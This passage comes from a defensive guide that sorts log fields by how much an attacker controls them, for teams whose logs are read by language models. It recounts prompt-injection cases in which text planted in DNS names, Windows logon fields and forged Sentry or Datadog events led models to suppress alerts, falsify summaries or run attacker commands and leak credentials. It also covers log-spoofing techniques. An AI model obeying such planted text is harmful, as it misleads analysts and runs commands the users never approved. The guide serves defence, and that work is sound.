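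Text in a query name can also reach a model. A practitioner's test, Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, gave several models the same 18 log events, eight of which contained injected text. One was a DNS query whose name spelled out an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and raise no alert. Cisco's 8-billion-parameter security model, Foundation-Sec-1.1-8B-Instruct, classified all eight injected events as informational. A reasoning version of the model described the query name as an instruction to suppress alerts but still followed it.

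Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model, did better, flagging four of the eight, including the DNS query and one in a user agent. The test used different wording in each field, so it can't show how much the field itself mattered. It does show that a model can read a DNS name as a sentence despite its punctuation.

### Email logs

| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sender | Mail system's size limit | Attacker-written | Free text by design |
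| Display name | Sender | Mail system's size limit | Attacker-written | It need not match the address |
| Sender's address | Sender | Format of an email address | Attacker-written | Checks may confirm only the domain |
| Attachment name | Sender | Mail system's size limit | Attacker-written | It need not describe the contents |
| Message-ID | Sender or the sender's software | Format of an identifier | Attacker-written | The sender can replace the generated value |
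| Name the sending server gives for itself | Sending server | Mail server's length limit | Attacker-written | The connection may succeed with a false name |
| Earlier Received lines | Earlier servers or the sender | Mail system's size limit | Attacker-written | The sender can invent them |
| Address of the sending server | Defender's server, from the connection | The sender must be able to receive replies there | Attacker-influenced | The sender can use a relay |
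| Time of receipt | Defender's server | Its clock | System-generated | Nothing in the message enters it |

A sender can write an email's Message-ID by hand, with words joined by dots or hyphens, or copy one from somebody else's message. The field is easy to misclassify because mail software generates most Message-IDs, and they usually look machine-made, with a string of letters and digits, an @ sign and a domain. The defender's own server often assigns a separate queue number on arrival, which is safer for finding a particular delivery.

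Each mail server that handles a message adds a Received line at the top, so the lines run from newest to oldest. In the invented headers below, `mx1.example.com` is the defender's server. It wrote the first two headers, and the other two arrived with the message.

```
Authentication-Results: example.com; dkim=pass header.d=partner.example
Received: from mail.partner.example ([203.0.113.24]) by mx1.example.com; Mon, 14 Sep 2026 09:12:44 +0000
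Authentication-Results: example.com; dkim=pass header.d=bank.example
Received: from branch.bank.example by mail.partner.example; Mon, 14 Sep 2026 09:12:40 +0000
```

The sender could have typed the lower Received line, which suggests that the message started at a bank, and the defender has no record of that earlier step. The upper line is better evidence, but its parts belong to different tiers. The defender's server observed the address 203.0.113.24 and took the time from its own clock. The name `mail.partner.example` is what the sending server called itself when it connected, and Wolf Solutions placed one of its injected instructions in that name. A parser should store the parts of the line separately, or a model that needs the address will also read the attacker's text.

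### Authentication-Results

The two Authentication-Results headers in the example have the same name and format, but a stranger wrote one of them. Mail engineers have long had a rule for this situation. The header, which dates from 2009, records what an organisation's border server found when it checked a message, so that mail programs and filters inside the organisation can use the result. One such check is DKIM, in which a domain signs a message and the receiving server verifies the signature. Each header begins with an identifier for the organisation or server that checked the message, here `example.com`.

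Usually nothing in the header proves who added it, so a sender can include one that names the recipient's own domain and reports a successful check, as in the third line of the example. Under Kucherawy's specification (RFC 8601), the receiving server must delete any header of this kind that bears its own organisation's identifier, unless the header came directly from another trusted server. It then adds its own results. In the example, it would delete the third line, and a filter inside the organisation would find only the first.

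The border server may also delete every Authentication-Results header, whatever its identifier. This is simpler and safer, but it discards results from trusted outside providers and can break signatures that cover the deleted headers. Kucherawy suggests a list of accepted servers as an alternative. Mail programs should ignore the header until an administrator has confirmed that the border server removes forgeries.

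Applying the rule takes some care. On the Postfix-users mailing list, an administrator of the Postfix mail server asked how to do it after noticing that one setting would apparently also delete the headers added by the organisation's own filter. The field's classification also depends on where the log is made. A sensor that copies headers before the border server cleans them will store the forged ones, as will a tool that extracts headers from a forwarded message attached to another, so the field is attacker-written in those logs.

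After the clean-up, the remaining header is attacker-influenced. The defender's server wrote it, but a sender can get a "pass" by registering a domain and signing mail with it. Kucherawy gives the example of an attacker who registers `examp1e.com`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Mail signed with this deceptive domain has a valid signature and correctly passes. The server also copies the domain into the header, so an attacker can place reassuring words in the server's verdict by registering a domain made of them.

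A "pass" may cover less of the address than a reader assumes. SPF, another check, tests whether a domain has authorised the sending server to deliver its mail. It does not verify the part of the address before the @ sign. Kucherawy advises servers to leave unverified data out of the header, because readers might take it as confirmed. If a server includes the full address anyway, the part before the @ sign is still attacker-written, even though the defender's own server added the header.

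## Classifying endpoint, identity and cloud fields

Logs from laptops, login systems and cloud accounts mostly describe people who already have some access, so the assumed attacker differs from the one for web and email logs. For process records, the attacker below is an intruder with an ordinary account on a Windows machine and no administrator rights. For failed logons, it is anyone who can reach a Windows machine over the network, and for cloud records, it is someone with stolen credentials. In all three cases, the sensors work as designed.

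### Process creation

An endpoint sensor can log a record each time a process (a running program) starts. Two such sensors are Microsoft Defender for Endpoint and Sysmon, a monitoring tool that Windows now includes, as Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* explains. The table covers fields that one or both of them log.

| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Whoever starts the process | Windows' length limit | Attacker-written | The process starts even if the program then rejects its arguments |
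| File name | Whoever saved the file | Characters and length the file system allows | Attacker-written | An intruder can rename any file they copy |
| Folder path | Whoever created the folders | Places where the account may write | Attacker-written | An intruder can create folders with any name |
| Working directory | Whoever starts the process | An existing folder | Attacker-written | The intruder can create the folder first |
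| Version strings | Whoever built the file | Format of the version block | Attacker-written | Nothing compares them with what the program does |
| Parent's name and command line | Whoever named and started the parent | Same as for the process itself | Attacker-written | The parent may be the intruder's own program |
| Signature status and signer type | Sensor, from the file | A short list of values | Attacker-influenced | The intruder picks which file to run |
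| File hash | Sensor, from the file | 64 hexadecimal digits for SHA-256 | Attacker-influenced | Any change to the file changes it |
| Parent's process ID | Kernel | A whole number | Attacker-influenced | The intruder picks which program launches another |
| Account | Windows | Existing accounts | Attacker-influenced | The intruder may have several to choose from |
| Process ID | Kernel | A whole number | System-generated | The intruder cannot pick the number |
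| Unique process identifier | Sensor | A fixed format | System-generated | Nothing the intruder writes enters it |
| Time of creation | Windows | The machine's clock | System-generated | Changing the clock takes administrator rights |

The sensor copies names, folders and version strings from files that the intruder may have made. It calculates the hash itself, but from the same files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, assigns the process IDs. An intruder can still influence the parent's ID, even without forging it, by having a different program launch the process.

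Whoever builds a Windows program file can set its version strings, which are easy to misclassify because they look like facts about the software. They can include the company, product, description and original file name. Microsoft's *StringFileInfo BLOCK statement* gives "Microsoft Corporation" as an example of a company name, and an attacker can type the same words into a malicious file. Defender logs six of these strings for every new process.

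The original file name lets software check whether a user has renamed a file. It exposes an intruder who renames a genuine Microsoft tool without also editing this string. Editing it breaks the file's digital signature, so if the file has a valid signature from a known company, that company wrote the file's strings, and an intruder could only have chosen which of the company's programs to run. The field's tier therefore depends on the signature, just as the tier of the user name in a web log depends on another field.

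The columns that Microsoft lists for Defender's process table include a signature status and signer type for the process that launched the new one, but not for the new process itself. If an intruder starts unsigned malware from PowerShell, a scripting tool that Microsoft signs, the record shows PowerShell's valid signature.

The command line can hold a lot of attacker text, but it is also one of the most useful fields for detection, so few teams could do without it. techbrunch's *Process Creation*, a guide to Sysmon, notes that MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques has more than 600 entries and that command lines help to detect hundreds of them. Windows omits the command line from its own process-creation event, 4688, until an administrator turns on a setting that Microsoft documents. An engineer who classified the event's fields from sample records collected before that change would have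 no entry for the command line.

An outsider with no account can write to this field too. When an employee opens an email attachment, Windows typically starts a program with the attachment's path as an argument, so the command line includes the file name the sender chose.

How to classify a folder path depends on the intruder's permissions. The techbrunch guide warns against telling Sysmon to ignore every program called `chrome.exe`, since an intruder can give malware that name. It recommends also requiring the folder under `C:\Program Files` where Chrome is normally installed. With an ordinary account, an intruder can run the programs in that folder but usually can't add to them, so a path that begins with it is attacker-influenced. An intruder with administrator rights could write there too. The guide's recommended rule also checks whether the file is signed, but the guide's list of process-creation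 fields doesn't include signature status, so a team should test the rule before relying on it.

### Failed Windows logons

Windows logs event 4625 whenever someone fails to log on. The table applies the tests to the field descriptions in Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on*.

| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted user name | Sender | At least 120 characters | Attacker-written | The account need not exist |
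| Domain | Sender | At least 120 characters | Attacker-written | The domain need not exist |
| Workstation name | Sender's machine | Not tested | Attacker-written | The machine reports its own name |
| Program that made the attempt | Windows, from the file | Characters and length the file system allows | Attacker-written | An intruder already on the machine can name the file |
| Source address | Windows, from the connection | The sender must be able to receive replies there | Attacker-influenced | The sender can connect through another machine |
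| Status and sub-status | Windows | A fixed list of codes | Attacker-influenced | The sender can provoke many of the codes |
| Logon type | Windows | A fixed list | Attacker-influenced | The sender picks how to log on |
| Computer that logged the failure | Windows | Its configured name | Attacker-influenced | The sender picks the target |
| Time | Windows | The machine's clock | System-generated | Nothing the sender writes enters it |

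Microsoft describes the workstation name as the name of the machine the attempt came from, but the value depends on what that machine sends. The field can also be empty because a login request in Kerberos, one of Windows' two main login protocols, has no place for a workstation name, according to a page on Microsoft's documentation site. The same page says the source address may be blank, may be 127.0.0.1 (the address a machine uses for itself), or may belong to a server that logged on for somebody else.

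The sub-status code shows whether an attempted user name matches an existing account. Code 0xC0000064 means no such account exists, so the name can be any text. Code 0xC000006A means the account exists but the password was wrong, which limits the sender to names the organisation created. The user name is attacker-influenced in the second case, but the domain should stay in the lowest tier in both cases, because the code doesn't show that anybody checked the domain.

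A parser also has to pick the right user name. Windows displays the event with two fields labelled "Account Name", under different headings. One is the account that reported the failure (the computer's own account in Microsoft's example), and the other is the name somebody tried. In the raw record, they are `SubjectUserName` and `TargetUserName`. Software that parses the displayed text can easily store the attempted name where analysts expect the reporting account.

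In January 2026 Neaves published a demonstration using this event. LevelBlue had withheld the demonstration from his earlier work on web headers while it dealt with Microsoft. Documentation he found online limited Windows user names to 20 characters, or about three words. He tried a 30-character name over SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, and Windows logged all of it. He then sent 120 characters as the user name and 120 as the domain, and Windows logged both in full. That is room for about 40 words, and he didn't look for the upper limit. The documented limit probably applies to existing accounts, whereas a failed logon can contain any name that someone tried.

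For the injection, Neaves began the user name with an ordinary administrator's name, then added an instruction to change the workstation name and source address in any summary. In the domain field he put a second instruction, not to mention the change, and he joined the words with underscores. The model's summary of the event listed a payroll workstation and a false address, and recommended investigating that address for malicious activity. It gave the account as Administrator with no domain, so neither instruction appeared in the summary. In this scenario, the attacker wants analysts to spend time on the payroll machine while the real attack continues elsewhere.

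The success rate is unknown, as with his web tests, but the length measurement is useful regardless of the model. Microsoft decided the issue did not need an immediate fix, so teams should assume that both fields can hold long text. The domain, which carried part of this injection, is missing from Pandey and Bhujang's list of attacker-controlled fields.

### Device and host names

The workstation name is one of many names that describe machines. These names look like inventory data, and on a well-managed network most of them are, but how we classify them depends on who can change them.

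| Name | Who can change it | Access needed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows computer that the company manages | Its administrators | Administrator rights on the computer | Attacker-influenced |
| Personal device enrolled for work | Its owner | An account that may enrol devices | Attacker-written |
| Name sent with a request for a network address | Whoever controls the device | A connection to the network | Attacker-written |
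| Remote computer in a remote-desktop session | Whoever controls that computer | A working login | Attacker-written until tested |

A hostname is attacker-influenced if a system enforces rules that leave little room for text, such as the 15-character limit on NetBIOS names. But a phone's owner can often name it anything, including a sentence with spaces. Devices that join a network usually request an address through the DHCP protocol, and the request can include a hostname of up to 255 bytes, or about 40 words. If the DHCP server logs that name unchanged, a visitor with a laptop can put text in the log without logging in.

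Defender's process records can include the names of two computers. `DeviceName` holds the name of the monitored computer, and `ProcessRemoteSessionDeviceName` holds the name of the computer at the other end of a remote-desktop session, which may belong to the intruder. Defender also assigns each monitored device an identifier, so analysts can distinguish monitored devices that share a name.

### Cloud audit records

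CloudTrail is the Amazon Web Services (AWS) log of requests to a customer's cloud account, such as a request to read a stored file or create a user. The limits in the table come from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, except those for the object key and the principal.

| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User agent | Caller | 1 KB, then cut | Attacker-written | Nothing checks it |
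| Object key (name of a stored file) | Whoever stores or requests the object | The storage service's limit on names | Attacker-written | A request can name an object that doesn't exist |
| Other request parameters | Caller | 100 KB in total, then left out | Attacker-written | Many of them accept free text |
| Error message | AWS service | 1 KB, then cut | Attacker-written | It may repeat text from the request |
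| Principal, for a role | AWS and the caller | An identifier plus up to 64 characters | Attacker-written | It includes a name that the caller chose |
| Event name | AWS, from the request | Actions that the service offers | Attacker-influenced | The caller picks the action |
| Access key ID | AWS | A fixed format | Attacker-influenced | An intruder picks which credentials to use |
| Source address | AWS, from the connection | Any address from which the caller can connect | Attacker-influenced | The caller can pick the network |
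| Event ID | CloudTrail | A fixed format | System-generated | Nothing in the request enters it |
| Event time | AWS service | The service's clock | System-generated | Nothing in the request enters it |

CloudTrail limits the user agent to 1 KB, or about 170 words, and the request parameters to 100 KB, or about 17,000 words. It cuts a user agent that is too long but omits the contents of oversized request parameters entirely. A caller who could get a service to accept parameters that large would put no text in the field, but would remove evidence from the log. AWS lets customers raise the maximum event size from 256 KB to 1 MB to make troubleshooting easier, and the user agent then keeps its full length unless the whole event exceeds 1 MB.

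A caller may be able to send a user agent that looks as if AWS set it. One example is `lambda.amazonaws.com`, which AWS documentation lists as the value for requests made with Lambda, its service for running code. In AWS re:Post's *IAM policy only allowed from Cloudshell?*, a user asks whether a policy could allow only requests from one AWS tool by checking for its user agent. The answer advises against this because callers can supply any value. The `invokedBy` field is better for identifying requests from AWS services because it names the service and is present only when a service made the request.

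When a web console sign-in fails because the user name is wrong, CloudTrail, unlike Windows, replaces whatever the person typed with a fixed string, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. AWS does this for privacy, since people sometimes type a password in the wrong box. The replacement also stops a stranger from using the field to send text to a model, but defenders can't see which names an attacker tried.

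An attacker can partly control the source address that CloudTrail records. Hunters, a security company, showed how an intruder with stolen credentials can create a private network in their own AWS account and send requests through a VPC endpoint, which connects such a network directly to AWS services. The victim's log then contains the internal address of the intruder's machine, which comes from a range the intruder chose. Help Net Security's *Detecting attackers obfuscating their IP address inside AWS* reports the researchers' advice to check the endpoint's ID instead. The record can also include the account that owns the endpoint. Livneh (2025), in *Source IP Spoofing in Cloud Logs*, tested the technique on Microsoft's and Google's clouds as well and found that each provider handled it differently.

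Manivannan and Alharthi divide nine values in a CloudTrail record into two groups, to separate those an intruder can write from those AWS computes. They classify the object key and user agent as client-supplied, and the time, source address, access key, principal, bucket (the container for stored objects), event name and error code as provider-derived. Most of the provider-derived values can't hold a message. In a three-tier classification, however, only the time is system-generated. An intruder can influence five of the other provider-derived values by choosing what to request, from where and with which credentials, and the principal can contain the intruder's own text.

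*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on attack text hidden in cloud logs. The models acted as debugging assistants and could run commands. They ran the planted command word for word in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model. Three of the 32 attacks were in CloudTrail events, but Shah doesn't report results by type of log, so the risk from CloudTrail fields in particular is unknown. The paper also observes that application error messages typically include the input that caused the error, which is a reason to put them in the lowest tier.

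### The name of a role session

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily by sending an AssumeRole request. The caller receives credentials for a limited session and must give that session a name of 2 to 64 characters. The name can contain letters, digits, underscores and a few punctuation marks but no spaces (AWS, *AssumeRole*), so it can hold about ten words joined by hyphens.

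AWS confirms that the principal identifier in CloudTrail includes this name when the request uses temporary credentials from AssumeRole. The name also appears at the end of the Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a longer identifier for the same caller. In this invented example, an intruder named the session `nightly-backup`:

```
"principalId": "AROAEXAMPLEROLEID:nightly-backup"
"arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/ReadLogs/nightly-backup"
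```

In the first line, AWS issued the part before the colon. The caller chose the rest, and could have entered a colleague's name or a reassuring phrase instead. Manivannan and Alharthi count the whole principal as provider-derived, so a system that followed their division would accept the session name as AWS's own data, including when it groups events into sessions.

An administrator can restrict which session names a role accepts. In an example from the AWS Security Blog, a role accepts only a session name that matches the caller's user name. An intruder with one stolen account can then use only one name, so the session name becomes attacker-influenced for that role. Other roles in the same company may lack the restriction, so the classification has to record which roles have it.

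AWS offers a second field, source identity, which stays the same if a session goes on to assume further roles. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* recommends it for finding out who used a role. But the caller supplies this value as well, again with up to 64 characters. An administrator who requires callers to fill it in must also restrict which values a caller may use. Otherwise, an intruder can enter someone else's name at the start, and CloudTrail will record that name throughout the session.

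If someone uses a role to reach resources in another customer's AWS account, the session name appears in that customer's CloudTrail log. An employee of a partner company could therefore write up to 64 characters in the defender's log using only the partner's credentials.

### Splitting compound fields

The principal is a compound field, a single value whose parts come from different writers. Software should split such a field and give each part its own tier. If it doesn't, the whole field takes the lowest tier of any part. In the example above, the role's identifier is attacker-influenced because an intruder can choose among the roles available to them. The session name is attacker-written, so the unsplit principal is too.

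Splitting a field is reliable only if an attacker can't put the separator in the part they control. AWS doesn't allow colons or slashes in session names, so in a role session the text after the colon in the principal, or after the last slash in the ARN, is always the session name. Other kinds of caller have different formats. If someone signs in through an outside provider such as Google, the principal can be the provider's name, an application ID and a user ID, separated by colons. The parser therefore has to check the identity type before it splits the value.

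CloudTrail often makes the split unnecessary because its record for a role session has a separate `sessionIssuer` section with the role's identifier and its ARN without the session name. A rule about a particular role can use those values, and a model can receive them without any text supplied by the caller.

A command line can't be split into trusted and attacker-written parts, because spaces separate the arguments but can also appear inside them, and Windows programs don't all interpret quotation marks in the same way. The whole command line should stay classified as attacker-written, even when it starts with the path of a trusted program.

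Normalisation can also undo a split if it copies the full ARN into a shared user-name field, because that field then becomes attacker-written for every product that uses it. Fields that collect miscellaneous data, such as Defender's `AdditionalFields` or CloudTrail's `additionalEventData`, belong in the lowest tier until a team classifies the individual values inside them. `additionalEventData` can contain up to 28 KB and varies from one event to the next.

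## System-generated values that an attacker can forge or steer

Values in the most trusted tier are reliable only if a working sensor produced the record and nobody changed it on the way to the log store. Otherwise, the attacker may have written the event time or process ID. Forging or altering a record usually requires control of a machine, but some services accept whole records from anyone.

### Three timestamps

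A record often has several timestamps, set by different machines. ECS has a field for each of the three timestamps in the table, and OCSF has rough equivalents.

| ECS field | What it records | Whose clock | Closest OCSF attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@timestamp` | When the event happened | Usually the machine where it happened | `time` |
| `event.created` | When an agent or pipeline first read the event | The agent's machine, often the same one | `metadata.logged_time` |
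| `event.ingested` | When the event reached the central store | The store | `metadata.processed_time`, though processing can happen before storage |

According to Elastic, the three times should run in this order under normal conditions, "assuming no tampering". In its sample values, the agent reads the event about a quarter of a second before the event reaches the store.

The invented records below come from one server. Its agent normally reads an event within about two seconds and delivers it a second later. In this example, the first record is genuine.

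| Record | Event time | First read | Stored | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:12:44 | 09:12:46 | 09:12:47 | Nothing |
| B | 09:40:00 | 09:12:51 | 09:12:52 | The agent read it 27 minutes before it happened |
| C | 03:10:00 | 09:12:55 | 09:12:56 | It took six hours to reach the agent |
| D | 09:12:40 | 09:12:58 | 09:12:59 | It took 18 seconds to reach the agent |
| E | 03:13:02 | 03:13:04 | 09:13:05 | It took six hours to get from the agent to the store |

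Record B is impossible unless one of the clocks is wrong. An intruder might produce record C by adding a line to a log file, for example to make a login appear to fall in a night-time maintenance window. In record D the intruder changed the event's timestamp by only a few seconds, which nobody could distinguish from the delay caused by a busy agent.

Record E comes from a machine whose clock an intruder with administrator rights set back. The agent runs on that machine, so its timestamp, `event.created`, is wrong by the same amount as the event time, and the two look consistent. The change shows up only in comparison with the store's clock. An intruder who controls the agent can also write any value into `event.created`, because the agent sends it as part of the record. Comparing the event time with `event.ingested`, which the store sets, is therefore more reliable.

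Some sources also number their events, and ECS stores that number in `event.sequence`. If the numbers rise while the timestamps go backwards, the clock has changed. This check needs no second machine, but an intruder who can rewrite the records can also renumber them.

Long gaps often have innocent causes. In *Possible to see sentry message arrival time?*, a forum user describes error reports that reach the server long after the errors happened because the phones had been offline. An outage delays all of a machine's records, so one late record among many on-time ones from the same machine deserves more suspicion than a late batch. To set a threshold, a team can measure the usual delay for each source.

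### Stores that correct the event time

Some log stores change the event time when it looks wrong, which can remove the gap between event time and arrival time before a rule checks for it. In an example from SolarWinds' documentation for Loggly, a log store, an event has the time 14:01 and arrives at 18:03. Loggly treats four hours of the difference as a time-zone error and the other two minutes as real, so it changes the event time to 18:01.

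This correction gives the right answer if the time zone was wrong. If a laptop recorded the event correctly at 14:01 and then spent four hours offline, the store replaces a true time with a false one. If an attacker forged the time, the correction shrinks the gap to two minutes, and a rule that alerts on long gaps does not fire.

Datadog, a monitoring service that also stores logs, accepts the sender's time within limits. Datadog's *Log Date Remapper* lists six attributes, including `timestamp` and `eventTime`, from which the service takes a log's official time. The service uses the arrival time only if it finds no usable date. It accepts logs dated up to 18 hours in the past or two hours in the future, so anyone who can submit logs can give one any time in that 20-hour window.

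A team can keep the evidence by storing the arrival time in its own field and comparing it with the source's time before any correction. It should also keep the uncorrected time. In ECS, `event.original` can hold the event's raw text, and OCSF has `metadata.original_time` for the time as the source reported it.

### Events that anyone can submit

A forged record is one that an attacker invents entirely and the collector accepts as real. If a service collects errors from web browsers, an attacker can forge a record without breaking into any system.

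Sentry is such a service. Developers add its code library to a website or app, and the library reports errors to Sentry using a Data Source Name (DSN), an address that contains the project's public key. The library runs in each visitor's browser, so any visitor can read the DSN. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes this as safe because a DSN only allows sending events, not reading them. It acknowledges that anyone can send events containing any information they want to an organisation, but calls such abuse rare.

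The table classifies the parts of a Sentry event by how far an attacker who has read the DSN can control them. It draws on Sentry's *Event Payloads* and the schema in Sentry's *Event*.

| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event ID | Sender | 32 hexadecimal digits | Attacker-influenced | Sentry creates one only if the sender leaves it out |
| Event time | Sender | A valid date and time | Attacker-influenced | The sender need not consult a clock |
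| Severity level | Sender | Five values | Attacker-influenced | The sender picks one |
| Server name | Sender | Not tested | Attacker-written | It need not belong to a real machine |
| Grouping fingerprint | Sender | Not tested | Attacker-written | It is a list of any strings |
| Tags | Sender | Under 200 characters each | Attacker-written | They are free text |
| Error message and extra data | Sender | 1 MB for the whole event | Attacker-written | They are free text |
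| Time received | Sentry | Sentry's clock | System-generated | Sentry sets it on arrival |

The event ID and event time are the easiest values to misclassify. AWS CloudTrail creates both itself, so they belong in the most trusted tier. In Sentry, the sender supplies both even for genuine events, so a sender-generated ID is not evidence of forgery. Sentry recommends creating the ID on the client because that makes lost events easier to trace, and its Elixir library generates both the ID and the time before sending an event.

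Sentry can correct the event time when the clock on the sender's device is wrong. According to Sentry's *Envelopes*, the correction uses `sent_at`, a time that the sender's library attaches when it transmits the event. An attacker can forge this value too. The time received is better for a timeline, but a team should first confirm that the server overwrites any value the sender supplies for it, because the schema lists it alongside the sender's own fields.

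A Sentry event may be up to 1 MB, enough for roughly 170,000 words. Sentry groups events into issues by fingerprint, so a forged event with a well-chosen fingerprint may end up among genuine errors.

### Tenet's tests on Sentry and Datadog

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, showed that forged Sentry events could mislead coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit code and run commands. Developers can connect these agents to Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services, and ask them to fix the latest errors. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes forged errors containing a false repair instruction formatted like Sentry's own guidance. Agents that followed the instruction ran the researchers' code with the developer's permissions.

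Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs and saw more than 100 agents act on the injected errors in controlled tests. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the affected agents belonged to more than 100 organisations, one of them a Fortune 100 technology company. The 2,388 figure counts all organisations that strangers could send events to, whether or not they let an agent read those events.

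Tenet extended the work to Datadog and presented it at DEF CON in August. A company's own machines send data to Datadog with a secret API key, which must stay out of browser and mobile apps because users could read it there. Those apps instead use a client token, which can submit logs, according to Datadog's *API and Application Keys*. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the researchers found more than 2,700 client tokens in web pages and in the headers that sites send with them. It also reports nearly 2,400 exposed DSNs for Sentry, which is a count of keys, whereas Tenet's June post counted organisations.

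The researchers used one of these tokens to plant a false alert that asked for an urgent diagnosis. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that when an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check for errors, it read the alert, ran the attacker's command and leaked cloud credentials. The errors reported in the Sentry and Datadog attacks never happened, whereas in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration the firewall accurately logged a real request in which only the user agent was hostile.

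Classifying the text fields correctly would have identified the part of each event that carried the instruction, but it would not have shown that the event was false, because a visitor's browser and an attacker send the same fields through the same channel with the same key. A rule that counts errors or reacts to a `fatal` severity level could therefore respond to a made-up outage, even if no language model reads the log.

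Sentry responded to Tenet's report by blocking the specific text used in the test, according to Hackread. An attacker can still use other wording. Customers can revoke a DSN, but the replacement has to go into the same web page, where an attacker can read it. Datadog recommends replacing client tokens regularly and notes that a token stays active after its creator's account is deactivated.

Separating the sources helps more. Sentry advises creating separate projects, with different DSNs, for an application's browser code and server code. The server's DSN doesn't have to appear in a web page, so fewer strangers can forge events for that project. It is still a weak secret, because nobody designed it to be one and Tenet found some DSNs in public code repositories. Browser events should go into their own dataset, where analysts and rules can treat every value from the sender as untrusted.

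### Syslog headers

Syslog, the format in which many servers, routers and firewalls send log messages over a network, has had the same weakness for decades. The sender writes the whole message, including the header that identifies the sender. Anyone who can reach an unprotected collector could send this invented line:

```
<86>1 2026-09-14T03:10:00Z payroll-db sshd 4121 - - Accepted password for mlopez
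```

The number 86 combines a category (10, for security messages) with a severity (6, for information) as 10 × 8 + 6. The format version, time, hostname, program name and process ID follow it. The two hyphens mark the message type and structured data, which the sender left out. Once parsed, the line looks like a record of a login on a payroll server.

The process ID in a syslog message doesn't have to be a number. The current standard allows up to 128 printable characters, or about 21 words joined by hyphens. The hostname can have up to 255 characters and the program name up to 48. On an open syslog collector, the process ID is attacker-written, but an engineer who assigned tiers from field names alone would put it in the most trusted tier, where the process ID in a Windows process record belongs.

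The collector can add more reliable values. rsyslog, a common syslog server, stores the address a message arrived from in `fromhost-ip`, separate from the hostname in the header, and the time it received the message in `timegenerated`. An attacker may still be able to forge the source address, because traditional syslog uses UDP, which doesn't require the sender to receive a reply. If a relay forwards the messages, `fromhost-ip` contains the relay's address for all of them.

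### False records from real sensors

An intruder on a machine can also make a genuine sensor record something false. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, lists two techniques that do this for process records.

In parent process ID spoofing, an attacker forges the record of which process started another. Windows lets a program that starts a new process name a different process as the parent. Windows does this itself when a user approves a request for administrator rights, so that the new program appears under the one that asked. An intruder can use it to make malware launched from a document appear to come from the desktop, so a rule that looks for a word processor starting a scripting tool finds no match. Windows' event tracing also records which process actually created the new one, and MITRE recommends comparing the different places where Windows stores the parent's ID.

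An attacker can also spoof process arguments. Windows keeps a process's command line in memory that the program that starts the process can change, so a sensor can log harmless arguments while the process runs with different ones. The command line is already attacker-written, so its tier stays the same, but its classification entry needs a correction because an analyst would otherwise assume that the program received the logged arguments.

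A similar problem affects some Linux sensors that trace system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as opening a file. The sensor reads the file name from the program's memory when the call begins, and the kernel reads it separately a moment later. If another part of the program changes the name in between, the sensor logs one file and the kernel opens another. Rex Guo and Junyuan Zeng demonstrated such races against Falco and Tracee, two open-source sensors, at DEF CON in 2021. A sensor can avoid the race by reading the copy the kernel has made for its own use. Which copy a sensor reads is rarely documented, so a log engineer may have to test it.

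These techniques alter particular values and can leave the record's other fields accurate. For example, a process with a false parent still has a correct process ID and start time. Unless the intruder has administrator rights, a team can lower the tiers of only the affected fields.

### Defender for Endpoint and its cloud service

Somebody else may be able to use the connection that carries records from the sensor to the store. InfoGuard Labs' *Analyzing and Breaking Defender for Endpoint's Cloud Communication* (2025) examined that connection for Microsoft's endpoint sensor. The program on each machine regularly polls Microsoft's cloud service for commands, such as one to isolate the machine from the network during an attack. Its requests include authentication tokens, but the researcher, Manuel Feifel, found that the service ignored them.

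Anyone who knew the machine's identifier and the organisation's identifier could request the machine's commands. Users with no special rights on the machine can read both identifiers. The service sends each command only once, to whoever asks first, so an attacker could take an isolation command before the real sensor did and reply that the machine was already isolated. The Defender portal then showed the machine as isolated while it was still connected.

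Isolation status looks system-generated by the tests for placing a field, because it has a few fixed values and the defender's own product displays it. But the portal depends on a reply that an attacker could send from a different computer. Feifel found the same weakness in the commands that collect files from a machine for an investigation. An attacker could return false data, or put malicious files among the evidence for an analyst to open.

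InfoGuard Labs reported the findings to Microsoft in July 2025. Microsoft rated them low severity, which Feifel disputes, and did not commit to a fix. By October the server was limiting how often a client could send some of the requests, which makes it harder for an attacker to get in first but doesn't identify the sender. The attacks need identifiers that an intruder would normally obtain only after breaking in. They also involve commands and replies, so they don't show that an outsider could forge Defender's ordinary process records. An earlier flaw found by the security company FalconForce, CVE-2022-23278, did affect the sending of alert data.

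### The channel-authentication rule

Sentry events, syslog messages and Defender's replies all show that the authentication of the channel that delivered a record limits how high a tier its fields can have. The channel is the route from the source to the collector, and its authentication is whatever proves who sent the record. To apply this limit, a team classifies a field with the usual tests, finds the highest tier the channel supports, and uses the lower of the two.

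| Channel | What it proves about the sender | Highest tier for values from the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry DSN or Datadog client token | They have read a public key | Attacker-influenced |
| Syslog over UDP | Nothing | Attacker-influenced |
| Secret key shared by many machines | They have a copy of the key | System-generated, except for values that identify the machine |
| Certificate issued to one agent | They have that agent's private key | System-generated, until an attacker controls the machine |

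On the first two channels, the most trusted tier a value can have is attacker-influenced, which applies when a parser forces the value to be a number or a date. Free text from the same sender is attacker-written. Values that the collector adds do not come through the channel, so they keep their tier as long as the collector is secure.

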